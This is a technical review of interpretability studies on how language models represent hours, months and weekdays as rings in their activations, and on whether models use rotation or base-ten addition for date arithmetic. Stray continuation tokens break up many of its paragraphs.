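| Model | Best shape for times | Score | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Circle | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Circle | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Semicircle | 1.15 | 0.68 |

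These scores come from a different way of splitting the data, which is why Qwen's is lower than the range above and Gemma's best shape is a semicircle instead of a circle.

The high scores for shuffled labels also make the ranking of the shapes less informative. Randomly scattered points, scaled as favourably as possible, would score about 1.0 against a circle but only 0.55 against a line, because the ideal distances on a circle are more alike and random distances come closer to matching them. The times scored 0.56 to 0.87 against a line. A circle would have beaten a line by a similar margin even if the activations had contained no information about the time.

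These weak scores seem to come from the last token of the prompt. The researchers report that they could not recover a well-organised shape there or at the answer, but they found a clear circle at the last token of the time expression. One explanation they offer is that the prompt contains times in the same format for both the action and the present moment, and that the two interfere by the end of the sentence.

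The last token of "16:15" is part of the minutes. In a model that keeps "15" whole, that token is identical for 4:15, 16:15 and every other quarter past. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into digits, so its last token is always "0" or "5". Any information about the hour in these activations must come from earlier tokens. The token being read isn't itself the number of the hour, which removes one obstacle and may be why the circle is clearer there, though the model could still have copied the hour across as an ordinary number. The fit also uses a linear projection chosen to produce a circle, so an open curve could pass as a circle, as it could with the circular probe.

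It is also unclear whether the models use this circle. When the researchers added noise to the activation on the last token of each time, accuracy fell less than in any of their other tasks, even when the noise affected the whole activation. They point out that the hour alone usually decides the answer, and they did not add noise to the hour's token.

When the prompt instead asked who had gone for a walk in the morning, the activations at the end of the prompt took a different shape, with a separate group for each part of the day. Unordered clusters scored best in all seven models, at 6.5 to 8.4. A circle scored only slightly lower, because the two differ little when there are only four groups.

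### Why the results differ

The three studies read different tokens in different kinds of sentence, so their results do not have to conflict.

| Study | Model | Does the task pass midnight? | Token read | Test | Result for hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | No, the weekday is fixed | Weekday after the time | PCA | One dominant direction |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | The hour | Circular probe on five components | Circle, no separate score |
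| Tiblias and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Yes | Last token of the time | Best-fitting shape | Clear circle |
| Tiblias and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Yes | End of the prompt | Best-fitting shape | Little or no structure |

The first two rows both used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't explain the contrast between them. The test explains part of it. PCA shows the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not they contain a circle. The other two methods search for a circle and can find one in directions that hold little of the variance. The prompt and the token probably matter as well. A time expression on its own may keep more detail about the hour, while the weekday token mainly has to encode whether it was early or late that day.

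These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction that hours form a ring. The circles come from tests that an open curve can also pass, while the single direction comes from a sentence in which hours should not wrap around. A more direct test would compare distances in the full activation space instead of a chosen projection. If hours form a ring, 23:00 should be about as close to 00:00 as to 22:00, and the numbers 23 and 0 should be much farther apart in sentences unrelated to time.

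## Months: what distorts the ring and what holds it together

Months lack most of the problems that hours have. Writers use the same twelve names everywhere, and most of these names rarely mean anything else, with "May" the main exception. Many other words, from "ski" to "beach", are associated with a time of year. Months are therefore the best case for finding out what a ring depends on.

### The second meaning of "May"

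In English text, "may" is usually a verb. Storan and colleagues counted 19,115 uses of it in their Wikipedia sample, about six times as many as for a typical month. To pick out the month, they kept a use only if a digit came directly before it, two digits came directly after it, or another month was next to it. That left 3,129 uses (16%), similar to the counts for the other months.

A word embedding gives each word one vector, even if the word has several meanings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proved under a simplified model of text that this vector is roughly an average of the vectors its meanings would have separately, weighted by how often each meaning occurs. They tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial words, so that they knew the true mixture. For GloVe, a widely used embedding method,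 the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

By this rule, the vector for "may" is 16% month and 84% verb. The verb has no season, so it adds nothing in the plane of the ring. "May" should therefore still point between April and June, but move most of the way to the centre and out of the plane towards verbs such as "can".

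The co-occurrence scores weaken in a similar way. Suppose the month of May appears with "April" ten times as often as chance would give, and the verb exactly as often as chance. The mixed word then appears with "April" only 2.5 times as often as chance, and its M* falls from 1.64 to 0.85.

*Polysemy Detection in Distributed Representation of Word Sense* (Oomoto, Oikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports this result in word2vec embeddings of lowercased Wikipedia text. The four nearest neighbours of "may" were "can", "should", "might" and "will", while the nearest neighbours of the other eleven months were all months. "March" and "August" also have second meanings, but they stayed with the months, probably because an encyclopedia seldom uses "march" as a verb or "august" as an adjective. The effect depends on how often a word is used in its other sense, not just on whether it has one.

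One such word noticeably lowers the score of the whole ring. When Storan and colleagues kept every "may", the average cosine similarity between the months and their predicted positions was 0.90, compared with 0.96 after filtering. If the other eleven months scored 0.96 both times, May must have scored about 0.24. However, the filter may slightly inflate the filtered score, since it keeps some uses of "may" because another month is next to them.

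Karkada and colleagues dealt with the problem by leaving May out when they computed the principal components of the word embeddings. An outlier like May can dominate a component. If May lay directly above the centre of an otherwise perfect ring, at a height of more than about 2.5 times the radius, PC1 would mainly separate May from the other months, and the ring would appear in PC2 and PC3. Leaving May out is reasonable, since its second meaning is a known cause of the distortion and affects only part of the shape, like the war-related kinks in the curve of the years. But it means that eleven months determined the plane of the published ring.

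### Context restores May

A language model can use context to distinguish the month May from the verb "may". When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the name of each month on its own, May was out of place on the ring in every layer. They then put each month in a prompt of the form "The month of the year is May". With this prompt, the distortion faded from layer to layer, and the months formed an increasingly regular circle.

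The prompt indicates that a month will follow, but not which one. That is enough to settle the meaning of "May", and the attention heads can carry this information to the token. The evidence consists of plots, and this prompt helps about as much as any prompt could, so it is unclear how fully May returns to its place in the ring in ordinary sentences.

The difference matters for experiments that use bare words. Singh, for example, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B each month on its own when testing for a straight line, so May might have been out of place there too.

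The ring can be uneven even when the months appear in context. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) maps activations to two dimensions with a neural network that tries to preserve which points are connected through chains of close neighbours. In this map, the months form a closed loop for every wording of the prompt, but June, July and August tend to be closer together than the winter months. Distances in the map are not distances between activations, so this is only weak evidence of uneven spacing in the model.

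### A component that tracks the number of tokens

Signals other than second meanings can also compete with the structure a researcher is looking for. Karkada and colleagues also studied the 48 contiguous US states, whose co-occurrence should depend on the distance between them. They gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The location of the US state" followed by a state's name, and ran PCA on the activations at the last token.

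The largest component was strongly active for states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia, New York and North Dakota, and did not follow geography. Karkada and colleagues left it out of their plots. The next components varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. A plot of the first two components would have mixed geography with the length of the name.

A signal that splits the months into two groups can displace the ring more easily than one outlier can. If half of the twelve months differed from the other half in some way unrelated to the season, that difference would become PC1 once the two groups were only 1.4 times the ring's radius apart. Token count does not split the months this way in Gemma, since each month name is a single token. It could split the hours, because "9" is one token in Gemma and "10" is two.

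### The ring without the month pairs

Surprisingly, the months still form a ring when their co-occurrence counts with one another are removed. Karkada and colleagues took the Wikipedia matrix for 25,000 words and replaced the count for every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which set all 144 entries in the 12 × 12 month block of M* to zero. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions and again left May out of the PCA. The months formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the original month–month scores, which the calculation no longer included.

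An embedding with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the zeros exactly. One with 1,000 keeps the seasonal pattern, which many words share, but loses the block of zeros, which involves only twelve words.

Where a sentence mentions January, February and snow, the experiment deletes the pair "January–February" but keeps "January–snow" and "February–snow". Deleting the whole sentence would remove those pairs too, making it a harder test.

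To find out which words hold the ring together, Karkada and colleagues built much smaller matrices from the twelve months and a few helper words, again with the entries between months set to zero. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order. The PCA included May this time, and the matrix probably contained no verbs such as "can" to pull it away. The number words "one" to "seventeen" did not work, since their co-occurrence with the months does not vary with the season. With the 100 most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very good, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√H, where H is the number of helper words. Words picked at random gave larger errors that fell more slowly.

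To choose the helper words, the researchers scored how seasonal each candidate was by comparing its vector with those of the twelve months in calendar order. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary vocabulary contains enough information to rebuild the ring, but not that someone could have found the right words without knowing the calendar.

Prieto and colleagues measured how much seasonal words depend on such connections in their autoencoder. Given "Christmas" alone, the autoencoder restored the word at a strength of only about 0.2, where 1 would be correct. The other words improved the result in 81% of test texts containing "Christmas", and "December" was one of those that helped. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, because directions spread evenly around a ring add up to about zero.

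### Time of year as a hidden variable

Researchers already knew of a similar effect in word analogies. Embeddings still place "king" and "queen" correctly relative to "man" and "woman" when the training text contains none of the pairs that define the relation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which every word has several yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female. Each attribute affects how words co-occur across the whole vocabulary, so a few missing pairs make little difference. In the paper's simulations, the structure also survived random noise and the removal of 85% of the words.

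Karkada and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a continuous one, the time of year t. It is a hidden variable, because the text need not state it. Each word i has its own time of year, t_i, and its frequency at time t is

P(i|t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

Here P(i) is the word's average frequency. The function g is the same for every word. It peaks at zero, falls off equally on both sides, and averages zero over the year.

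Now suppose that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of each other. The probability of seeing i and j together at time t is then P(i|t) P(j|t), and averaging over the year gives

P(i,j) = P(i)P(j) × average over t of (1 + g(t − t_i)) (1 + g(t − t_j))

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, two terms with a single g, and one term with the product of both. The single terms average to zero, which leaves

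P(i,j) = P(i)P(j) (1 + K̃(t_i − t_j)), where K̃(Δ) = average over u of g(u) g(u + Δ)

The co-occurrence of two words therefore depends only on the gap Δ between their times of year. The kernel, K(Δ) = log(1 + K̃(Δ)), is the logarithm of this co-occurrence relative to chance, and it is close to M*.

For example, let g be a cosine wave with amplitude 0.8, so that each word is 80% more frequent than average at its peak and 80% less frequent half a year later. K̃ is then a cosine wave with amplitude 0.32. Two words that peak at the same time of year occur together 1.32 times as often as they would by chance, and two words that peak half a year apart occur together 0.68 times as often.

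### Why 144 entries hardly matter

If N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, the kernel gives a circulant matrix, whose modes are waves, as in the derivation of the ring. The eigenvalue of the wave that goes round k times a year is approximately

μ_k ≈ N × average over t of K(t) cos(2πkt/T)

where T is the length of the year. Every eigenvalue is proportional to N, because each additional seasonal word strengthens the same pattern. In the example, the once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of about 0.16 N, or 160 for 1,000 words.

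The eigenvector equation shows what this means for a single month. In a mode v with eigenvalue λ, January's coordinate satisfies

λ v(January) = sum over all words j of M*(January, j) v(j)

The sum has one term for every word, and only twelve of these terms are for months. If there are 1,000 evenly spread seasonal words of equal strength, deleting the month pairs removes 1.2% of the sum. If months were five times as strongly connected to each other as to other words, the deletion would remove about 6%. Every month loses the same share, so the ring shrinks slightly but keeps its order.

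Karkada and colleagues make the argument precise with two standard theorems. Weyl's theorem limits how far a change to a matrix can move its eigenvalues. No entry of M* exceeds 2 in absolute value, so setting a 12 × 12 block to zero can move an eigenvalue by at most 24. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors can turn, roughly to the size of the change divided by the gap between the eigenvalues. With 10,000 seasonal words in the example, the plane of the once-a-year wave would turn by less than 1°. The effect of the deletion disappears as N grows.

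This proof does not explain the experiment with ten helpers, where the months made up more than half of the 22 words and the deletion was large. That result can be explained more simply. Each month still had scores with ten words from different parts of the year, and these scores show where the month belongs. January and February, for example, both score high with winter words and low with summer words. Number words score about the same with every month, so their scores don't help distinguish the months.

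The model is also simpler than real text in giving every word the same seasonal curve. "Ski" is surely more seasonal than "shirt". If the curves are cosine waves with different heights a_i, the formula becomes

K̃ = ½ a_i a_j cos(2π(t_i − t_j)/T)

Each word then keeps its angle on the ring, but its distance from the centre is proportional to a_i. "May" fits this description. If only 16% of its uses follow the calendar, its curve is 16% as high as an unambiguous month's, and its distance from the centre shrinks by the same factor that Arora and colleagues' rule gives.

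### Which other cycles have support

The mechanism implies that a cyclic concept with few supporting words should have a fragile ring, or none. Researchers could test this for any cycle by deleting the co-occurrences among its own values, as for the months, and seeing how many other words it takes to restore the ring. Nobody appears to have run this test for hours or letters, so what follows is inference.

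Support from associated words cannot be the only factor. Many more words go with a particular month than with "VII", yet the months lost their order before the Roman numerals did in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues.

Hours probably have enough supporting words. The number words themselves are more likely to be the weakness because, like "may", they have other common uses. If a tenth of the uses of "22" and "23" are clock times, their daily curves are a tenth as high as those of words that refer only to a time of day. By the formula above, the excess co-occurrence between "23" and "midnight" then falls to a tenth, but the excess between "23" and "22" falls to a hundredth because both curves are lower. A ring of hours would therefore depend more on words such as "midnight" than on the hours' co-occurrence with each other. It would also be small, and the ordinary order of the numbers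 could easily outrank it. Gupta and colleagues found a single dominant direction for clock time at the weekday token, but they did not vary the supporting words, so their result does not test this.

A prompt about clock times could strengthen the ring, just as naming the category restored May in Gemma. But the missing step from 23 to 0 would still have to come from words that appear on both sides of midnight, such as "asleep" or "night".

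Letters have almost no such support. "Apple" may occur with "A" in children's alphabets, but it doesn't occur progressively less often with "B" and "C", as "ski" does with months further from January. Hardly any words belong to a region of the alphabet, so its order has to come mainly from how often letters occur with each other. If researchers deleted these co-occurrence counts for both letters and months, the order of the letters should largely disappear from word embeddings, while the order of the months should remain.

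## Weekdays: a continuous ring or seven separate states

The ring of months has other words between its points, such as "winter" between December and January. The ring of weekdays looks emptier. When Engels and colleagues first plotted it, the activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. A smooth curve can easily be drawn through the seven clusters, but the plot doesn't show whether a point halfway from Monday to Tuesday would represent something in between, such as midnight, or doubt about which of the two days it is.

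According to Gupta and colleagues, a model represents weekdays as a continuous ring only if some inputs produce activations on the arcs between the days and moving an activation along an arc changes the model's behaviour as an intermediate value would. They found little sign of either, though some of their tests are much stronger than others.

### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues looked for values between the weekdays by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane in which the weekdays alone differ most. The "very late" version of each day lay towards the next day, and the "very early" version towards the day before. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. The evidence was a plot without measured angles, and it cannot show how far the phrases moved outside that plane.

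An experiment on weekday arithmetic replaced the day's position in the circle's plane at layer 5 with points from a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. But the experiment recorded only which of the seven days scored highest, so it could not show whether the model represents anything between them.

Wurgaft and colleagues used the same method as for letters to track how the output changes along the ring. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and fitted a closed curve through the seven average layer-28 activations, one for each correct answer. When they steered the activation at the token just before the answer along this curve, the probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Steering along a straight line instead made the probability jump between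 days that are not neighbours, as it had between letters, and some of it went to words that are not days.

The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's normal outputs. Steering in a straight line moved the outputs 2.7 times as far from this curve as steering along the ring did. The researchers also chose outputs along the curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started on the straight line but ended closer to the ring than to the line (R² of 0.77 for the ring and 0.42 for the line).

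The arcs therefore have orderly effects at layer 28, but this doesn't show that the model uses them without steering. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, describes the model's own activations and outputs as seven clusters each. Both curves interpolate between these clusters. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, but the in-between points in that comparison came from the fitted curves, not from the model.

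### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at a much earlier layer. They wrote 20 sentence templates without arithmetic, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and filled each with all seven days. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations on the weekday token at layer 2, moved the activation along it in equal steps, and recorded the effect at the full stop. They avoided questions about weekdays because these push the model to pick a day. Weekday names get 74% of the next-token probability in such questions, compared with 2% in their sentences.

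Moving around the ring in equal steps hardly changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days, so a full circuit produced seven plateaus. This contrast grew as the signal passed through the later layers.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually blended the activations of one prompt into those of another after the first layer. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For pairs with similar meanings, it changed almost evenly. Untrained models showed no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. The flat stretches are the plateaus in the title of *Activation plateaus*. If a model's normal activations lie on such plateaus, high sensitivity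 on the arcs suggests that the model does not normally produce activations there.

Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly the layer-28 activation responds to a tiny change at layer 2. Their measure of this sensitivity was the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation. They calculated it at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and these low regions extended outwards past the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

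The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them, for tiny changes in different directions.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the weekdays | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

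In Llama and Mistral, a small move along the ring has a far larger effect between days than at them. Seven separate states would produce this pattern, because only a move between days can switch the model from one day to the other. The contrast is small in other directions and absent in GPT-2 XL. The argument that the arcs are unfamiliar to the model relies on the contrast across all directions together, which is only 12% in Llama, so the steps are better evidence than the spokes.

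Gupta and colleagues also did not run these tests on a concept that clearly varies continuously, such as colour, for comparison. They leave that to future work. Janiak and colleagues found that the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger models, so steps might also appear between close values of a continuous concept.

### Do the steps come from the weekday names?

The seven steps might come from the seven weekday names in the vocabulary rather than from how the model represents days. Steering around the ring strongly changes the next-word scores for those names, even where their probabilities are tiny.

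Gupta and colleagues therefore removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output before calculating the probabilities. The changes became much smaller, but all seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and the directions the model uses to score them were no closer to those of the weekday names than a random token's direction is. The researchers acknowledge that the weekday names account for much of the effect's size, but the names don't explain why it peaks seven times.

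### Why layer 28 looks smoother

Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response when they steered at layer 28, so the data from the two studies are consistent. An activation at layer 28 passes through only a few more layers before the output, while one at layer 2 passes through almost the whole model. Each layer can shrink differences around a single day and enlarge differences between days. *Activation plateaus* had linked plateaus to the number of layers between the change and the measurement, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) leaves as many layers there as possible for this reason. Janiak and colleagues also got smoother jumps when they blended activations after the seventh layer instead of the first.

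A simple calculation shows why a late layer gives smooth results whether or not the points in between mean anything. Suppose the rest of the model only applies a fixed linear map that turns the activation into a score for each day. Move the activation in a straight line from Monday (t = 0) to Tuesday (t = 1), and let Tuesday's score minus Monday's go from −3 to 3. Of the probability that the two days share, Tuesday then gets

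1 / (1 + exp(3 − 6t))

In quarter steps, the values are 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. The same smooth change would occur between "dog" and "cat", although no animal lies between them.

The order of the days also follows partly from the method. Wurgaft and colleagues' curve passes exactly through every day's average, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday has to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

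The two experiments differed in more than the layer. When Gupta and colleagues used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, they again found steps at layer 2 and a smooth response at layer 28, but they steered the day named in the question at layer 2 and the answer at layer 28. They could not do the reverse, because the answer was not yet readable at layer 2, and by layer 22 changing the day in the question no longer changed the answer. The growth of the steps after a single change at layer 2 is therefore better evidence than this comparison that depth matters.

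Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept. This makes sense for controlling the model's answer, and their finding that the curve works better than a straight line still holds. But a late layer is a poor place to test whether the model treats a point between two days as meaningful, because few layers remain that could use that point.

### Late on Monday is still close to Monday

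Gupta and colleagues repeated the test of early and late times in Llama 3.1 8B, using the clock-time sentences described earlier. Early hours moved a day towards the previous one and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral, but the largest shift was only 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the arcs between days represented the hours, midnight would lie halfway between two days, 22° to 30° from each, which is about four times the largest shift.

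Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days by similar amounts, so the size of the shifts for clock times is not evidence of a clock. Those shifts did follow the hour, though, so they are probably not just noise.

The steering experiment on predicted hours, described earlier, tested whether the model uses the ring as a clock. The researchers moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day, which would be 12 hours on such a clock, but the predicted hour barely changed. A random step of the same size had a similarly small effect. An equally large step off the ring, from "early" to "late", did change the prediction, so the model can respond to steps of this size. This is strong evidence that Llama does not use the ring to represent the time of day.

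### Monday or Wednesday

The mixed outputs that Wurgaft and colleagues observed suggest another meaning for the arcs, uncertainty between two days. A ring would represent this awkwardly because Tuesday lies halfway between Monday and Wednesday, so the angle alone could not distinguish "Monday or Wednesday" from "Tuesday".

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that named two days with varying degrees of confidence, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from "always" for the first day and "never" for the second, through "sometimes" for both, to "never" for the first and "always" for the second. At layer 28, the activations on the full stop gathered along the spokes of the two days and did not fill the arc between them.

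As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre. With "sometimes" for both days, their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than in the most certain sentences, while the angle to the nearest spoke stayed about the same. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76–95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. The researchers analysed the two groups separately because averaging a group near Monday with one near Wednesday would give a point between them where there might be no activations. Five other sets of wordings, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

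The test is weakest for neighbouring days, and the arcs between those days are the ones in question. Their spokes were too close together to separate the groups cleanly, so the clear evidence comes from days two or three apart. The researchers also read the activation after a finished sentence, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues steered the activation at the token just before an answer. At that token, a model that gives two days similar probabilities may well have an activation between them.

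Wurgaft and colleagues have some evidence from that position. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, and larger additions made the model less certain. The average activations for additions of 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days formed separate rings, arranged in a curved cylinder. Greater uncertainty therefore moved them off the original ring instead of along it. But averaging by correct answer could hide individual questions whose activations fell between two days.

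### Weekdays in ordinary text

The arcs could also represent something nobody has thought of. To look for it, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring at layer 28 and projected the rest onto that plane.

The weekday activations formed seven separate clusters once the researchers removed the shift caused by the preceding text. Before that, they seemed to fill the arcs between days, because activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To remove the shift, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23, which indicates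 that the preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together, without rotating the ring.

Subtracting the average is reasonable, because a shift shared by Monday and Thursday does not move either day towards its neighbour. However, all these excerpts ended in the name of a day, where an intermediate value is perhaps least likely. At later tokens, the ring shrank to roughly a tenth of its size and the day was usually hard to read, so intermediate values would be difficult to detect there.

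### Where the days sit and what lies between them

These experiments do not contradict the co-occurrence theory, which concerns only the positions of the seven days. Karkada and colleagues derive each word's coordinates from how often it appears with other words. Their formula would also give coordinates for a hypothetical day numbered 1.5, but the theory does not predict how later layers respond to a point between two words. Gupta and colleagues' measurements agree with the theory's predictions. The seven averages kept their calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28, and the gaps of 44° to 60° are not far from the 51° of a regular heptagon.

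The evidence counts against a different claim, that the ring is a continuous manifold. That claim requires every point on the curve, including those between the seven days, to represent some value of the concept.

The co-occurrence theory allows other words to lie on the arcs. In Karkada and colleagues' model of the year, each word has its own time, which need not match that of any month. "Weekend" could likewise lie on the arc between Saturday and Sunday, even if "Saturday" never moved along it. Excerpts ending in the names of days could not show whether "weekend" lies there.

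Whether the arcs between days should represent anything also depends on what the concept is. If it is just the seven days, there are no values between them, so Modell and colleagues' hypothesis that values and directions correspond continuously requires nothing on the arcs. If it is time passing through the week, the arcs should represent the hours, but in Llama 3.1 8B they do not appear to.

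## Date arithmetic: adding in base ten despite a ring

A model could use the ring of weekdays for arithmetic even if nothing lies between the seven days. On a clock face, adding four hours means turning the hand four steps, and passing twelve needs no special rule. According to the functional explanation, models form rings because rotation solves this kind of problem. According to the co-occurrence theory, the ring results from how often words appear together, whether or not the model calculates with it.

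### How rotation solves modular addition

The idea comes from small networks trained only to add modulo a fixed number P, like the one that Prieto and colleagues trained with P = 113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes the method that one such network learned. The network first turns each input, a and b, into the cosine and sine of an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/P for some whole number k. It then adds the angles with the usual trigonometric formulas, such as

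cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

With P = 12 and k = 1, August is at 8 × 30° = 240°, and moving six months ahead adds 180°. The total of 420° is the same angle as 60°, which is February. February scores 1, but January and March score almost as high, at cos 30° ≈ 0.87. Adding a second wave with k = 5 widens February's lead. February's total rises to 2, January and March drop to 0, and the next-highest months, December and April, have 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks use three to eight waves at once.

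The method also generalises. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts that such a network, after training on 30% of the possible pairs, got all the others right. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this rotation method the Clock and describes a second method that networks learn, the Pizza, which also works on circles. Which one a network learns depends on its width and on how strongly it uses attention.

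If large language models work out dates by rotation, they should have a ring of 7 weekdays, 12 months or 24 hours where they compute the sum. Questions that pass December should be no harder than others, since a ring has no end. The models should also compute the answer directly, without distinguishing a sum of 3 from a sum of 15 when both mean March. A model that cannot do date arithmetic would not need the rings for this purpose.

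### Patching the ring at the input word

The first evidence from large models seemed to support the functional explanation. Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", starting from every weekday and adding one to seven days, and a similar set for months. They took the highest-scoring day or month as the model's answer.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
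|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

In Mistral and Llama, they fitted a ring to the activations on the starting day or month. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the ring and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts, so later layers could identify the day only from the position on the ring. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as pasting in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day.

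A ring fitted inside the weekday plane from the earlier SAE search worked nearly as well at Mistral's layer 8, even though that plane was not chosen for this task. It also worked at layer 6, where the ring fitted directly to the layer-8 activations had almost no effect.

This is strong evidence that later layers can read the day from the ring, but it doesn't show that they rotate it. A model that had memorised all 49 answers would also change its answer if it read a different day from the ring. So would a model that converted the day into an ordinary number before adding.

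GPT-2 is a problem for the functional explanation because it has rings of weekdays and months but does no better than chance at date arithmetic. Its rings must have another origin, unless they help with something simpler, such as naming the next day. Both larger models failed at general modular addition, with prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡", even though counting days is the same kind of problem.

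### The sum forms at layer 18

Feucht and colleagues looked for where Llama 3.1 8B does the calculation. They asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with steps of up to two full cycles, and compared them with plain additions of numbers from 1 to 100.

The model's mistakes already suggested that it wasn't rotating. It got every month question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the answer fell past December. For weekdays, it got 95% right within the week and 65% past Sunday. Questions that pass the end of the cycle tend to involve larger steps, which explains some of the difference. But even with steps of at most twelve months, the model correctly answered only about two-thirds of the questions that passed December.

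To locate the sum, the researchers patched small sets of directions at the last token, as they did to change the starting hour. For example, if the directions hold the starting month, patching them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

The change came in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) of layer 18, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Just before this MLP, patching could replace either the starting point or the size of the step in at least 93% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Patching could now replace the answer instead, in 85% of cases for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. The answer to plain additions appeared at the same place.

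They found no ring for the answer at layer 18, since their circular probe recovered one reliably only from layers 22 to 25. On its own, this is weak evidence that layer 18 has no ring, because one could lie outside the five components the probe searched. At layer 25 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see a ring for the answer only after subtracting everything that depended on the starting day alone or the step alone. The positive findings at layer 18 are stronger evidence.

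### Fourteen instead of February

Feucht and colleagues tested whether a model finds the month six months after August by rotation. They took the activation from "six months after August" and patched the directions that hold the answer into an unrelated addition prompt. The model answered 14, a number it would not have represented if it had simply rotated from August to February.

Across all month questions, patching produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month. Two months after January and twelve months after March are both March, so they would be at the same point on a ring of twelve months, but the patched activations gave 3 for the first and 15 for the second.

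The 60% includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified because sums of months never need one. This makes numbers with the same last two digits similar, as years a century apart are in Gemma.

Patching in the other direction also worked. The activation from "6+8=" made the model answer February to any month question. These patches succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time for each of the three cycles.

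These experiments also help explain the model's mistakes when the answer falls past December. The model gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, but patching its activation into an addition prompt gave 30, the correct sum. Patches from incorrectly answered questions gave the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of the errors therefore arise when the model converts the sum back into a month, a step that rotation would not require.

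### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

The circles the model uses at layer 18 represent ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain additions to read the cosine and sine of 2πn/T from the activation, where n is the sum and T is a period from 1 to 150. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The sum's position on each circle gives its remainder when divided by that circle's period, so the circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

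The researchers applied the same probes to the date questions and again found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, although 7, 12 or 24 would suit the tasks better. This is consistent with Gould and colleagues' earlier finding that numbers and months share directions for the last digit.

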